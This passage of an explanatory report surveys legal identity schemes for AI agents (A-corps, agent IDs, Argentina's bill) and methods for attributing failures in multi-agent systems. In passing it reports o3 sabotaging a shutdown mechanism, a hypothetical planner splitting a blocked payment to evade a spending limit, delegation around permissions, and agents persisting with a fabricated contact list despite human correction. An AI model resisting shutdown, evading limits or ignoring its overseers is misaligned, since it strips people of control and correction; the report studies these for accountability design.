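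Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that the law might use. "Thin" identity ties each act of an AI to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. This is hard because people who fear liability have a reason to make their agents difficult to trace, and starting another instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity. "Thick" identity divides AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that would otherwise do the same thing again.

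Kulveit advises checking whether a conclusion about AI still holds under different ideas of what counts as one individual. If the homeowner must answer for everything their agents do, it makes no difference whether there was one Claude or 18, so thin identity passes this test. Thick identity fails it by design, because a penalty works only if someone has drawn the boundary between individuals in the right place.

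Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, as an example. Whenever either of them does wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and give her own money to Betty before a court can seize it. The law must treat the first pair as two agents and the second pair as one. A Brazilian court faced a version of this problem when a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was a child's father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

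Arbel and colleagues infer from tests by Palisade Research that some AI models care about their copies in a self-interested way. In those tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers added a sentence saying that this was the only copy and would never run again. If Arbel and colleagues are right, switching off one copy while others remain is a weak penalty. But the models may have been responding to the more dramatic wording of the added sentence.

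### Is it enough to find the human?

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity will leave many harms undeterred. A principal may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a careful principal cannot watch every decision an agent makes, since people use agents to avoid making those decisions themselves. Arbel and colleagues compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Punishing only Walmart would be perverse, because the employee knew the plan and could have prevented the murders by not committing them.

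The comparison leaves out that an owner who cannot check each decision can still choose a less autonomous agent, limit its spending or decide not to use one. Strict liability encourages all of these precautions without anyone having to work out the agent's goals. It is weakest when the owner cannot pay or cannot be found, and in those cases Arbel and colleagues have their best argument for going further.

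### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues' solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Their proposal would create the legal entity first and let the AIs organize themselves inside it, whereas general arguments for AI legal personality usually start with an agent that has already been identified.

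Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, like a signature that nobody else can forge. The human owner would give control of it to a managing AI, which could then issue tokens granting more limited permissions to other AIs. In the home-network story, Claude would control the certificate. It might let its first copy inspect the network settings but not change them, let its twelfth copy spend up to $100, and let GPT-7 read the settings to give advice. Banks and other businesses would check that a token covered the proposed action, but would not need to know which AI had presented it.

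A public registry would record the keys for checking these signatures, the A-corp's owners and the limits on each agent's authority. A business could check a signature almost instantly, as a web browser verifies a website's certificate. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the token back to the main key, the A-corp and its owners.

Any action an AI took with a valid token would legally be the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee was acting outside the job, but an A-corp could not argue this about its AIs. The A-corp's human owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its assets with their own, used it for fraud or directly ordered the wrongdoing.

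Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to prefer dealing with registered A-corps, but they think the law will eventually have to require registration for AI agents that deal with the public. A pedestrian cannot choose which AI-driven car will hit her, and a money launderer may prefer an agent that nobody can identify. Agents would then have to present credentials, and businesses would have to check them or risk sharing liability.

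The system would have helped Shambaugh only if GitHub had required MJ Rathbun to have a credential to open an account. Even then, he might not have learned the owner's name immediately. Arbel and colleagues want the registry to disclose ownership, but they also compare the credential to a credit card, which need not reveal its holder to the shop unless investigators ask.

### Would an A-corp behave as one agent?

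The registry would provide thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on the fact that an AI needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve anything. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI can pursue its goals only while it has money and computing power.
2. An A-corp holds these resources, and a court can take them away if the A-corp causes harm.
3. The managing AI therefore has a reason to give wide powers only to AIs that share its goals, and to monitor the rest.
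4. An A-corp whose manager chooses badly will waste its resources and fail, leaving the better-organised ones.

For example, suppose one instance of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first manages the A-corp, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy a ticket. It could extend these powers as the second proved reliable. Nobody outside would need to know either instance's goals, because the A-corp as a whole would mostly pursue the manager's goals.

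Arbel and colleagues provide an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. This supports the idea that a model can respond to a penalty it knows about. Their claim that groups of AIs will organise themselves into coherent units relies on economic reasoning and a comparison with human firms.

The reasoning is weaker for short-lived agents. An instance that will finish its task in ten minutes may have no reason to protect next year's supply of computing power. Arbel and colleagues would answer that the manager plans further ahead and would restrict the instance. But this requires a manager whose goals extend well beyond the current task, and many users may not want to create one.

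Selection also favours survival rather than good conduct. Suppose an A-corp has £50,000 and can earn another £10,000 by skipping a safety check, with a 5% chance of causing a stranger £2 million of harm. The average harm is £100,000, but the A-corp can lose at most the £60,000 it would then have, so its average loss is only £3,000. Even a perfectly coherent A-corp would therefore profit from skipping the check. Courts could reduce the problem by making the owners of underfunded A-corps pay, and Arbel and colleagues are willing to abandon limited liability if experience shows that it works badly. Compulsory insurance, which List proposed for high-stakes AI, would also help.

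A certificate cannot show that an agent acted for good reasons. If a fraudulent email causes the payment system's planner to send money to a new account, the planner will still sign the payment with a valid token. The supplier will know which A-corp to sue, but the company will still have to find out why its checks failed.

### Objections to A-corps

Much like Cranefield and Oren, Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty can change behaviour without fear, in reply to the objection that a fine cannot frighten software.

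A more serious objection is that an AI might behave well until it has enough power to do as it likes, and that an A-corp would help it acquire that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that an A-corp's property would be visible to the law and could be confiscated, whereas an AI without an A-corp might gather resources secretly. They add that other A-corps would benefit from a stable legal order and help defend it. But if many A-corps run on the same model, they may not be independent, for the reasons Kulveit gives.

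They also consider the worry that A-corps would come to own much of the economy and leave humans with little power. They answer that the profits from automation will otherwise probably go to a few technology companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. The tax proposal assumes that voters would still control the government after A-corps had become very rich.

A-corps could also fail because of their human owners. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all the profits and close the company. The managing AI would then gain little from looking after the company's property. They suggest that a sensible owner might pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the profits on its own goals, but an owner who wanted a tool would have little reason to do so.

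Other scholars reject the basic idea. Arbel and colleagues cite the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who argued in 2018 for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. LoPucki also objected that such businesses could move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues respond that governments could deny unregistered agents access to American markets and computing power. They also cite Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who argue that technical and commercial systems already restrain AI agents considerably and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy them. If they are right, thin identity would mostly be enough, and the law would have much less need for A-corps.

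### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's government has proposed a company form that resembles an A-corp. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create a category of company that AI would operate, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill would also replace the general companies law of 1972. After the deregulation minister defended the bill in committee, Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) reported that it had prompted concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

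Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reported in July that the bill required these "non-human corporations" to have a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. A promoter is normally the person who sets up a company. On those terms, the bill was stricter than the A-corp proposal, because a victim could pursue the promoter for the full loss without having to count the AIs.

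The terms may since have changed. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that in August the government decided to amend the bill, mainly the part on automated companies, after criticism. It was still a bill on 27 September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void. El Mostrador's version of the same article added that Milei had promised AI companies "limited liability" that week, at the United Nations and to business audiences. If that promise replaced the promoter's unlimited liability, victims would depend on whatever money the company had.

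### Identifiers for AI systems

A lighter proposal would give AI systems identifiers but no legal status. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest an ID for each instance, which they treat as roughly one chat session. The ID would combine a unique code with information such as safety test results, earlier incidents and any other instances that the instance had created. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to find the aircraft's maintenance history.

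One way to count AI agents is to give each chat an ID. A new chat gets a new ID, and a saved chat keeps its ID when the user reopens it. If a user asks for a second answer and continues the conversation from both answers, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original. These rules do not have to follow an AI's goals, because they are meant to help people trace what happened.

For example, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents through different AI companies. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company an ID that links it to the original agent. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to that agent and, with the AI companies' records, to the user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might also find the user through internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

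An ID is useful only if others can verify it. In the home-network story, the unidentified AI said it was a build of Claude, but any program could have said that. Chan and colleagues propose that the company issuing an ID sign it digitally and bind it to the instance's output. A user could still break the link between two instances by manually copying the text of one conversation into another, or lend an ID to someone else. People who run agents on their own machines, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would need a separate way to obtain IDs. A stolen or forged ID could lead investigators to accuse an innocent user, and records of an agent's actions could reveal private information.

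Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people. A service could limit how many requests it accepts from an agent without an ID, but should not exclude the agent altogether. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said such schemes were still at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work on a large scale.

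*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving every agent a permanent ID and a named human owner who is genuinely accountable for it. The owner would be easy to find, but a company could still choose the wrong person. For example, it could name the employee who signs off the payments as the owner of the planner and both checkers, making him a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

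## Whether a failure can be traced to one component

A company that can identify all its agents still has to find out which of them went wrong. Suppose the planner in the invented payment system proposes a payment to a fraudster and both checkers approve it, although the payment needed only one approval. The planner made the first mistake, but the checkers were supposed to catch it. Computer scientists have ways to calculate how much each part contributed to such an outcome. Since 2025 they have also tested whether software can find the faulty part from a record of what happened.

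### Degrees of responsibility

The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway. This works for the planner, because there would have been no payment without its proposal, but it fails for the checkers. If checker A had rejected the payment, checker B's approval would still have let it through, and the reverse is also true, so by this test neither checker caused the harm.

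Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by counting how far each component was from deciding the outcome. Their degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the component's choice decided the outcome. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter's choice decided the outcome, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters is decisive and has a degree of 1.

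For the fraudulent payment, leaving aside the employee who signs it off, the steps are:

- **Planner:** nothing else has to change, because withdrawing the proposal would have stopped the payment. So k = 0, and the degree is 1.
- **Each checker:** the other checker would have to reject the payment first. So k = 1, and the degree is 1/2.

These figures add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total. A checker's lower figure means that repairing that checker alone would not have stopped the payment, so it is not good news for the company.

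Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, because the formula measures how close a choice came to being decisive. By design, it leaves out the agent's intentions and the other actions open to the agent, both of which matter for moral responsibility. Still, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the formula broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

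Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as an agent's expected degree of responsibility given what it knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows who. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the information checker A has makes fraud 2% likely, and checker B is certain to approve. Checker A's degree of blame is 2% × 1/2, or 1%. If checker A should also have looked up the supplier's old bank details, and these would have made fraud 80% likely, its degree of blame by that standard is 40%. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar dispute over a doctor who did not know about a drug's side effects. A lawyer would argue about what the doctor should have known, which the formula cannot determine.

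### Shapley shares

The degree of responsibility can also be the same in very different cases. Someone whose single vote wins an election 1–0 has a degree of 1, and so does each of the 100 people whose votes win an election 100–99. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the Shapley value, from game theory, might distinguish these cases. The lone voter would be credited with the whole result, and each of the 100 voters with one hundredth of it.

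To calculate a component's Shapley value, imagine the components joining one at a time. Each receives credit for whatever changes when it joins, and its share is the average over every possible order. The fraudulent payment needs the planner and at least one checker, so there are six orders to consider:

| Order of joining | Component that completes the payment |
|---|---|
| Planner, checker A, checker B | Checker A |
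| Planner, checker B, checker A | Checker B |
| Checker A, planner, checker B | Planner |
| Checker B, planner, checker A | Planner |
| Checker A, checker B, planner | Planner |
| Checker B, checker A, planner | Planner |

The planner completes the payment in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Each checker completes it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) starts instead from the groups that could have prevented the outcome. Here the planner could have prevented it alone, and the two checkers could have prevented it together. The resulting shares are the same. The method also distinguishes players who had enough information to prevent a harm from players who could have prevented it only by guessing what the others would do.

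### One review stage or two checkers

Now suppose the company records the two checkers as a single review stage, which approved the payment. If the review stage had rejected the payment, it would not have gone through, so k = 0 and the stage's degree of responsibility is 1, the same as the planner's. The two components can join in only two orders, and each completes the payment in one of them, so each has a Shapley share of 1/2.

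Bringing the employee back in changes the figures again, assuming that he approved the payment too:

| Components in the description | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, checker A, checker B | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Planner, review stage | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Planner, checker A, checker B, employee | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 5/12, 1/12, 1/12, 5/12 |
| Planner, review stage, employee | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

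Every row describes the same messages passing between the same programs. The rows differ only in how finely they divide the system, yet the checkers' combined share ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. If different companies supplied the planner and the checkers, each would have reason to prefer a different row.

The effect grows with the number of checkers. If the company ran ten checkers, any one of which could approve a payment, and all ten approved this payment, the planner's share would be 10/11 and each checker's would be 1/110. If the ten checkers were described as one review stage, that stage's share would still be 1/2. A supplier could therefore make its product look almost blameless by running more copies of it.

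It is more accurate to describe two checkers as one stage if they run on the same model with the same instructions. They will usually make the same mistake, so it makes little sense to ask what would have happened if only one had made it. If they use different models and examine different documents, an investigator should describe them separately. Chockler and Halpern allow for this kind of judgement by letting the modeller rule out unreasonable contingencies.

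Adding an observable can matter as much as merging two components. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If the model records only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. Suzy's rises to 1, unless the modeller assumes that Billy's accurate throw could not have missed.

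These figures don't determine who should pay. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time and Billy has no money, American law may let the owner recover the whole $100 from Suzy, even though her degree of responsibility is 1/2.

### Finding the faulty step

Engineers call a more practical version of this problem failure attribution. When a multi-agent system fails, they want to know which agent made the mistake, and at which step, so they can fix it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models can identify the agent and the step for them.

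The Who&When benchmark contains failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions. A program assembled most of these systems, each for one particular question, but the benchmark also includes Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. For each of 184 failures, three experts identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their judgements before discussing them.

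Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. A model that read one step at a time was better at finding the exact step, but did so in only 14.2% of cases. On the automatically assembled teams, whose logs had at most ten steps, a model that read the whole log found the right step less often than random guessing would. On the longest logs, every method almost never found the step.

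The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across Magentic-One's failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive mistake. That could help an engineer decide which agent to improve, but a supplier could not use it to find out what had happened to its own payment.

The scores were low partly because the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not everything it had been given to read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both for 220 failures of three systems. With this fuller record, a GPT-4o program that could look up individual steps identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the background information about the system, the same program scored 54% and 17%.

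Chen and colleagues also let the program check the steps it had flagged. It reran the task up to a suspect step, changed the input so that the agent would avoid the mistake, and examined the next three steps. This raised its accuracy to 66.7% in identifying the responsible agent and 33.3% in identifying the step. They did not run the tasks to the end, because many failures came from the design of the system, and correcting one mistake might not have made the task succeed. Early mistakes were often the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the program found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, perhaps because an early planning error does no visible damage until much later.

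Accuracy has improved since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), published in August, describes a method that removes irrelevant detail from the log before a model reads it. In October, *BLADE* (2026) reported the highest accuracy so far for finding the step, averaged over five sets of failures.

| Work | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
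| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| *BLADE* (October 2026) | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different models and sets of failures. In the *BLADE* tests, a model that was just given the whole log found the right step in 52.0% of cases, so much of the progress probably comes from better models or easier cases rather than cleverer methods.

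Finding the step responsible for a failure is generally still harder than finding the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was markedly worse at finding the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

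Even the best of these methods chooses the wrong step about four times in ten. A mistake that an engineer could correct with another repair becomes an injustice if it leads a company to discipline the wrong employee. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that failure attribution sometimes decides who is held accountable, and warns that a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation".

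### Which mistake counts as decisive

These scores measure agreement with human experts, who must decide which mistake matters most. Zhang and colleagues chose the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. *CoLFA* (2026) also looks for the earliest decisive mistake, but notes that agents may correct their errors later in the run.

Chen and colleagues instead looked for the step at which failure became inevitable, taking each component's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it through, they assign the failure to the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until then. Their labels therefore reflect a view about each component's duties, and a program that scores well on their benchmark has learned to apply that view as well as to identify causes.

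In the payment example, the choice of rule changes which component is responsible. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the planner is responsible, because it made the first mistake and correcting that mistake would have stopped the payment. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the first checker to approve is responsible, because one approval was enough.

However, if the employee also counts as a component, the company could still have stopped the payment up to the moment he approved it. The rule would then make him responsible for every fraud sent to him for review, which is how a moral crumple zone arises. Chen and colleagues applied their rule only to software. Anyone who extended it to people would first have to ask whether the reviewer had enough time and information to catch the mistake.

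Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also emphasises the responsibility of whoever receives a faulty input. Under Burgess's "Downstream Principle", an independent agent can promise only its own behaviour, so a receiver is responsible for what it chooses to accept. The planner would answer for accepting the invoice, the checkers for accepting the planner's proposal, and the employee for accepting the checkers' output. Burgess holds the owner of an AI agent ultimately responsible for it and thinks investigators will rarely find a single culprit. The principle is least convincing when the receiver cannot realistically refuse, as when an employee has a daily quota of approvals.

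When a failure needs more than one correction, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most. Suppose the planner overpays one invoice by £5,000 and pays a £2,000 invoice twice. The company would still lose money if only one mistake were corrected, but correcting the overpayment would recover more, so that is the decisive error. This is a sensible way to prioritise repairs, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody was at fault for the duplicate payment.

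Experts can disagree even about which steps were mistakes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three hired experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs, without guidance about the correct strategy. They disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might think it reasonable to begin by writing code. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, annotators agreed fairly well before discussion, scoring 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They shared a rule for choosing the decisive step, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

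As a remedy, In and colleagues propose keeping all the experts' answers and ranking the steps by how many experts marked them. They sampled several answers from a language model, and these matched the range of expert opinion well. They conclude that the earlier low scores came from tests that accepted only one answer, not from weak models. That is probably part of the explanation, although a test that accepts several answers may also be easier to pass.

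### Asking the agents what went wrong

A single model reading a long log may miss things that the agents involved could point out. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agents investigate their own failures. A language model first lists every part of the system that could have failed, including people and equipment. Each agent reviews its own conduct and what it saw of the others. The agents then read one another's reviews, question one another and vote privately on which parts were at fault.

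The method adds up the votes, giving the most weight to a vote in which an agent names only itself as the cause. In a system with seven components, such a vote has a weight of 0.75, while a vote that names one other component has a weight of about 0.61. On 121 failures from Who&When, agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly identified the component at fault 57.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a single model reading the whole log.

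Discussion between agents made them less accurate in one test, where researchers planted a single fault in each session of a simulated trading firm with 12 agents. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points with two of the three models tested and by about 13 with the third. The sessions also happened to include an unrelated problem, a data feed that reported company results from the future. Most reviews mentioned the feed, and the agents then converged on blaming the analyst who used it.

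Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got better results when each agent reviewed the session and voted without seeing the others' reviews, so that no review could influence another. This version beat the single model in all nine combinations of model and test.

The scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because it was given the number of components at fault, which an investigator of a real failure would not know, and named that many with the most votes. The method also did much worse when several components were at fault. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic for children with cerebral palsy, the full method with DeepSeek identified 68% of single faults but only 29% of combined faults.

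The clinic is unusual among these tests because people could be at fault too. In some sessions, a parent pressed the clinic to exceed the recommended number of treatments. Agents running on DeepSeek identified the parent in 31 of the 50 sessions that involved this fault, but agents running on two other models did so in none and 5. If a company relied on its agents to investigate themselves, they might therefore overlook the people involved, and nobody outside the company could correct them.

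### Shares from a single run

Researchers in this area have also used Shapley shares, but calculating them for real systems takes a lot of computation because the usual approach is to rerun the task with every possible group of agents. Language models may also respond differently each time, so an investigator may learn little about the original failure from the reruns. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) instead calculate the shares from a single run.

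One method uses a language model to divide the final answer into the points an examiner would score. The model then traces each point back through the earlier messages and records which agents supplied or changed the information. Suppose one agent finds a key piece of evidence, a second rewords it, and a third uses the original version to write the answer. The contributions of the first and third agents are enough to support the answer, so each receives half the credit and the second receives none.

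Jiang and colleagues tested their method on a team of three agents that answered medical questions. The method made 85.7% fewer calls to language models than an exhaustive calculation. It ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.814, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The method measures how much each agent contributed to an answer, not how much damage its failure would do. Jiang and colleagues found cases where the two differed. In the payment system, a checker that writes only "approved" adds almost nothing to the content, but its approval can release £18,000. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that no single map of the information flow is correct, because the map depends on which statements the analysing model treats as equivalent. In their experiments, different models produced different maps but similar estimates of each agent's share.

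### Failures with no faulty component

All these methods look for parts that failed, but many failures come from how the parts fit together. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure in more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems. Poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. *Dittany* (2026) lists the main areas of failure as specification and system design, alignment between agents, and checking the work and knowing when to stop.

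The payment system could fail in all three ways. A failure caused by the rule that one approval is enough would be a failure of system design. If the planner writes an amount in euros and a checker reads it as pounds, the agents are poorly aligned with each other. If a checker approves a payment without opening the invoice, the fault lies in checking the work. Only the last failure can clearly be traced to one agent. Either agent could have prevented the currency confusion, the planner by stating the currency or the checker by asking.

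*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes which agent caused an outcome from who authorised that agent to act. Failure-attribution benchmarks cover only causes, and their logs usually contain no managers, suppliers or customers. With MJ Rathbun's full log, an engineer using a good attribution method might find the step at which the agent began to research Scott Shambaugh. But the operator's decision to let the agent publish without review was not a step in the log, and finding the agent's step would not identify the operator.

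*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also describes three reasons why investigators may fail to find a cause. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but hard to interpret. The third reason is "diffuse causation", where the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, so there is no decisive step to find. Under the framework, only the participating agents together can then be responsible. That is still too narrow if people put the agents in a situation where they were likely to fail.

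In the earlier version of the payment example, a manager decided that one approval was enough, and six months later an engineer gave the two checkers different things to examine. One checker then approved a fraudulent invoice because the amount was correct, as its instructions required. A program that had to name a faulty step could name the planner's proposal or the checker's approval, but not the manager's decision or the engineer's change, because both came before the log began.

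## What each level implies for overseeing multi-agent systems

An investigator could find the manager's approval rule and the engineer's change to the checkers only if the company had recorded them. How a company describes its software partly determines what it records and whom it allows to intervene. In the payment example, the company could treat the software as a tool, treat the planner and the checkers as agents, or treat the software, the staff and the rules as one system.

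### Three designs for the same payments

If the company treats the software as a tool, it oversees the software much as it would a new machine. Engineers test the planner and the checkers on old invoices, including known frauds, before the software handles real payments. The vendor documents what the software is for, which model it runs on and what it does badly. The company repeats the tests whenever the model changes. As the named owner, the head of payments can switch the software off and must answer for what it does.

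Testing the parts separately can be very misleading. Suppose an invoice needs approval from only one of two checkers. One examines bank details and rejects 99% of fraudulent accounts, while the other examines amounts and wrongly rejects only 1% of correct ones. Both do well in their own tests, but they stop an invoice with a correct amount and a fraudster's account only if both reject it. If their decisions are independent, the chance of that is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1%.

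*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends testing the agents together, starting with a few in a closed environment and introducing faults such as corrupted messages. It acknowledges that engineers have to repeat each test many times, because the same starting point can lead to different results. Simplified tests may also differ greatly from real use.

If the company treats the planner and the checkers as agents, it manages them more like staff. Each has its own identity and permissions. The planner may propose payments but not release them, and a checker may approve invoices only up to a set amount. The company keeps a record of each agent's decisions and mistakes, and an engineer can suspend any agent.

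Permissions are harder to enforce when agents can delegate. If the planner lacks permission to release money, it might ask an agent that has it to send a payment, and that agent might treat the request as authorised. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends rechecking permissions at every important action and giving each sub-agent narrower powers than the agent that started it. Shutting down an agent should also shut down its sub-agents, which might otherwise keep running with nobody in charge.

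But an agent can stay within its permissions and still let a fraud through, as the checker that examines amounts did, and its record would show no violations.

If the company treats everything as one system, it also records who changed a rule and why. After a fraud, reviewers examine those decisions along with the agents' logs. Contracts require the software vendors to keep records and help with investigations. The company also limits how it combines agents. For example, two checkers with different jobs must approve a payment, and payments pause automatically if they total more than £200,000 in any hour.

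An investigator may need to look beyond the agent that made the first mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment in mid-2025 in which four agents were organising an event. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 model referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and asked another, running on Claude Sonnet, to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others then treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them there was no list. Suspending the first agent would have left the file in place. A label showing which agent had created the file, and on what evidence, might have exposed the mistake. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies.

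| Description | What the company records | Who can stop a payment, besides the employee who signs it off | Which failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Test results, versions, intended uses and the owner's name | The owner, by switching off the software | Parts that pass their own tests but work badly together |
| Agent | Each agent's identity, permissions, messages and past mistakes | An engineer who suspends an agent, or software that enforces permissions | Authorised payments under a bad rule, and decisions people made before the log began |
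| System | Rule changes, workloads, contracts and earlier incidents | Anyone the rules or contracts name, or an automatic limit | Single mistakes too small to reach a limit, and outside agents whose owners have signed nothing |

### What the records must contain

All three designs depend on records, but a company can keep many records and still be unable to explain a payment. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that someone followed a process from evidence that lets an investigator reconstruct a decision and judge whether the process was adequate. An entry showing that the employee approved a payment at 14:32 is evidence that he followed the process. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would also need to know which documents he saw, which approval rule was in force and what the checkers had reported.

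Solozobov gives three reasons why this is harder with AI agents: a decision may be spread over many small steps, the evidence may be spread over several companies' records, and responsibility for each step may be unclear. He compares four kinds of decision system against six groups of information that a good record should contain. A system of fixed rules could supply five of the six fully, while a system of AI agents could supply none of them fully. This is his own analysis using a scheme he designed, so it shows where to expect gaps but doesn't measure how often real companies have them.

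*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor must be able to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the record is genuine. Suppose the planner proposes a payment of £18,000, a spending limit blocks it, and the planner then proposes two payments of £9,000. A log of only successful payments would omit the blocked attempt. Similarly, if the company requires a telephone call to confirm every new bank account but the log has no field for these calls, the log cannot show whether staff followed the rule.

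Engineers can make a log harder to falsify by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the next code no longer matches. A digital signature also lets outsiders verify the log without trusting the company. But a signature added after an incident cannot prove that nobody altered the log before it was signed.

Nian and colleagues measure how well a log shows who was responsible for each relevant action. They trace the action from the person or system that carried it out back to the person who originally asked for it, and call this path a responsibility chain. Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole chain an auditor can recover from the log. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered, counting back from the action and stopping at the first gap.

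Here is an invented log of four actions behind one payment:

| Action | Full chain | What the log identifies | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner proposes the payment | Planner, manager | Planner, manager | 2 of 2 |
| Checker approves it | Checker, planner, manager | Checker, planner, manager | 3 of 3 |
| Sub-agent looks up the bank account | Sub-agent, checker, planner, manager | Sub-agent, checker | 2 of 4 |
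| Payment tool sends the money | Payment tool, employee, planner, manager | Payment tool | 1 of 4 |

An auditor can recover the whole chain for two of the four actions, so attribution completeness is 2/4, or 50%. Attribution chain depth is (2 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 4, or 2 links, while the full chains average 3.25. The last action has the worst record because several employees share the password for the payment tool. Giving each of them a separate login would let the auditor recover at least one more link.

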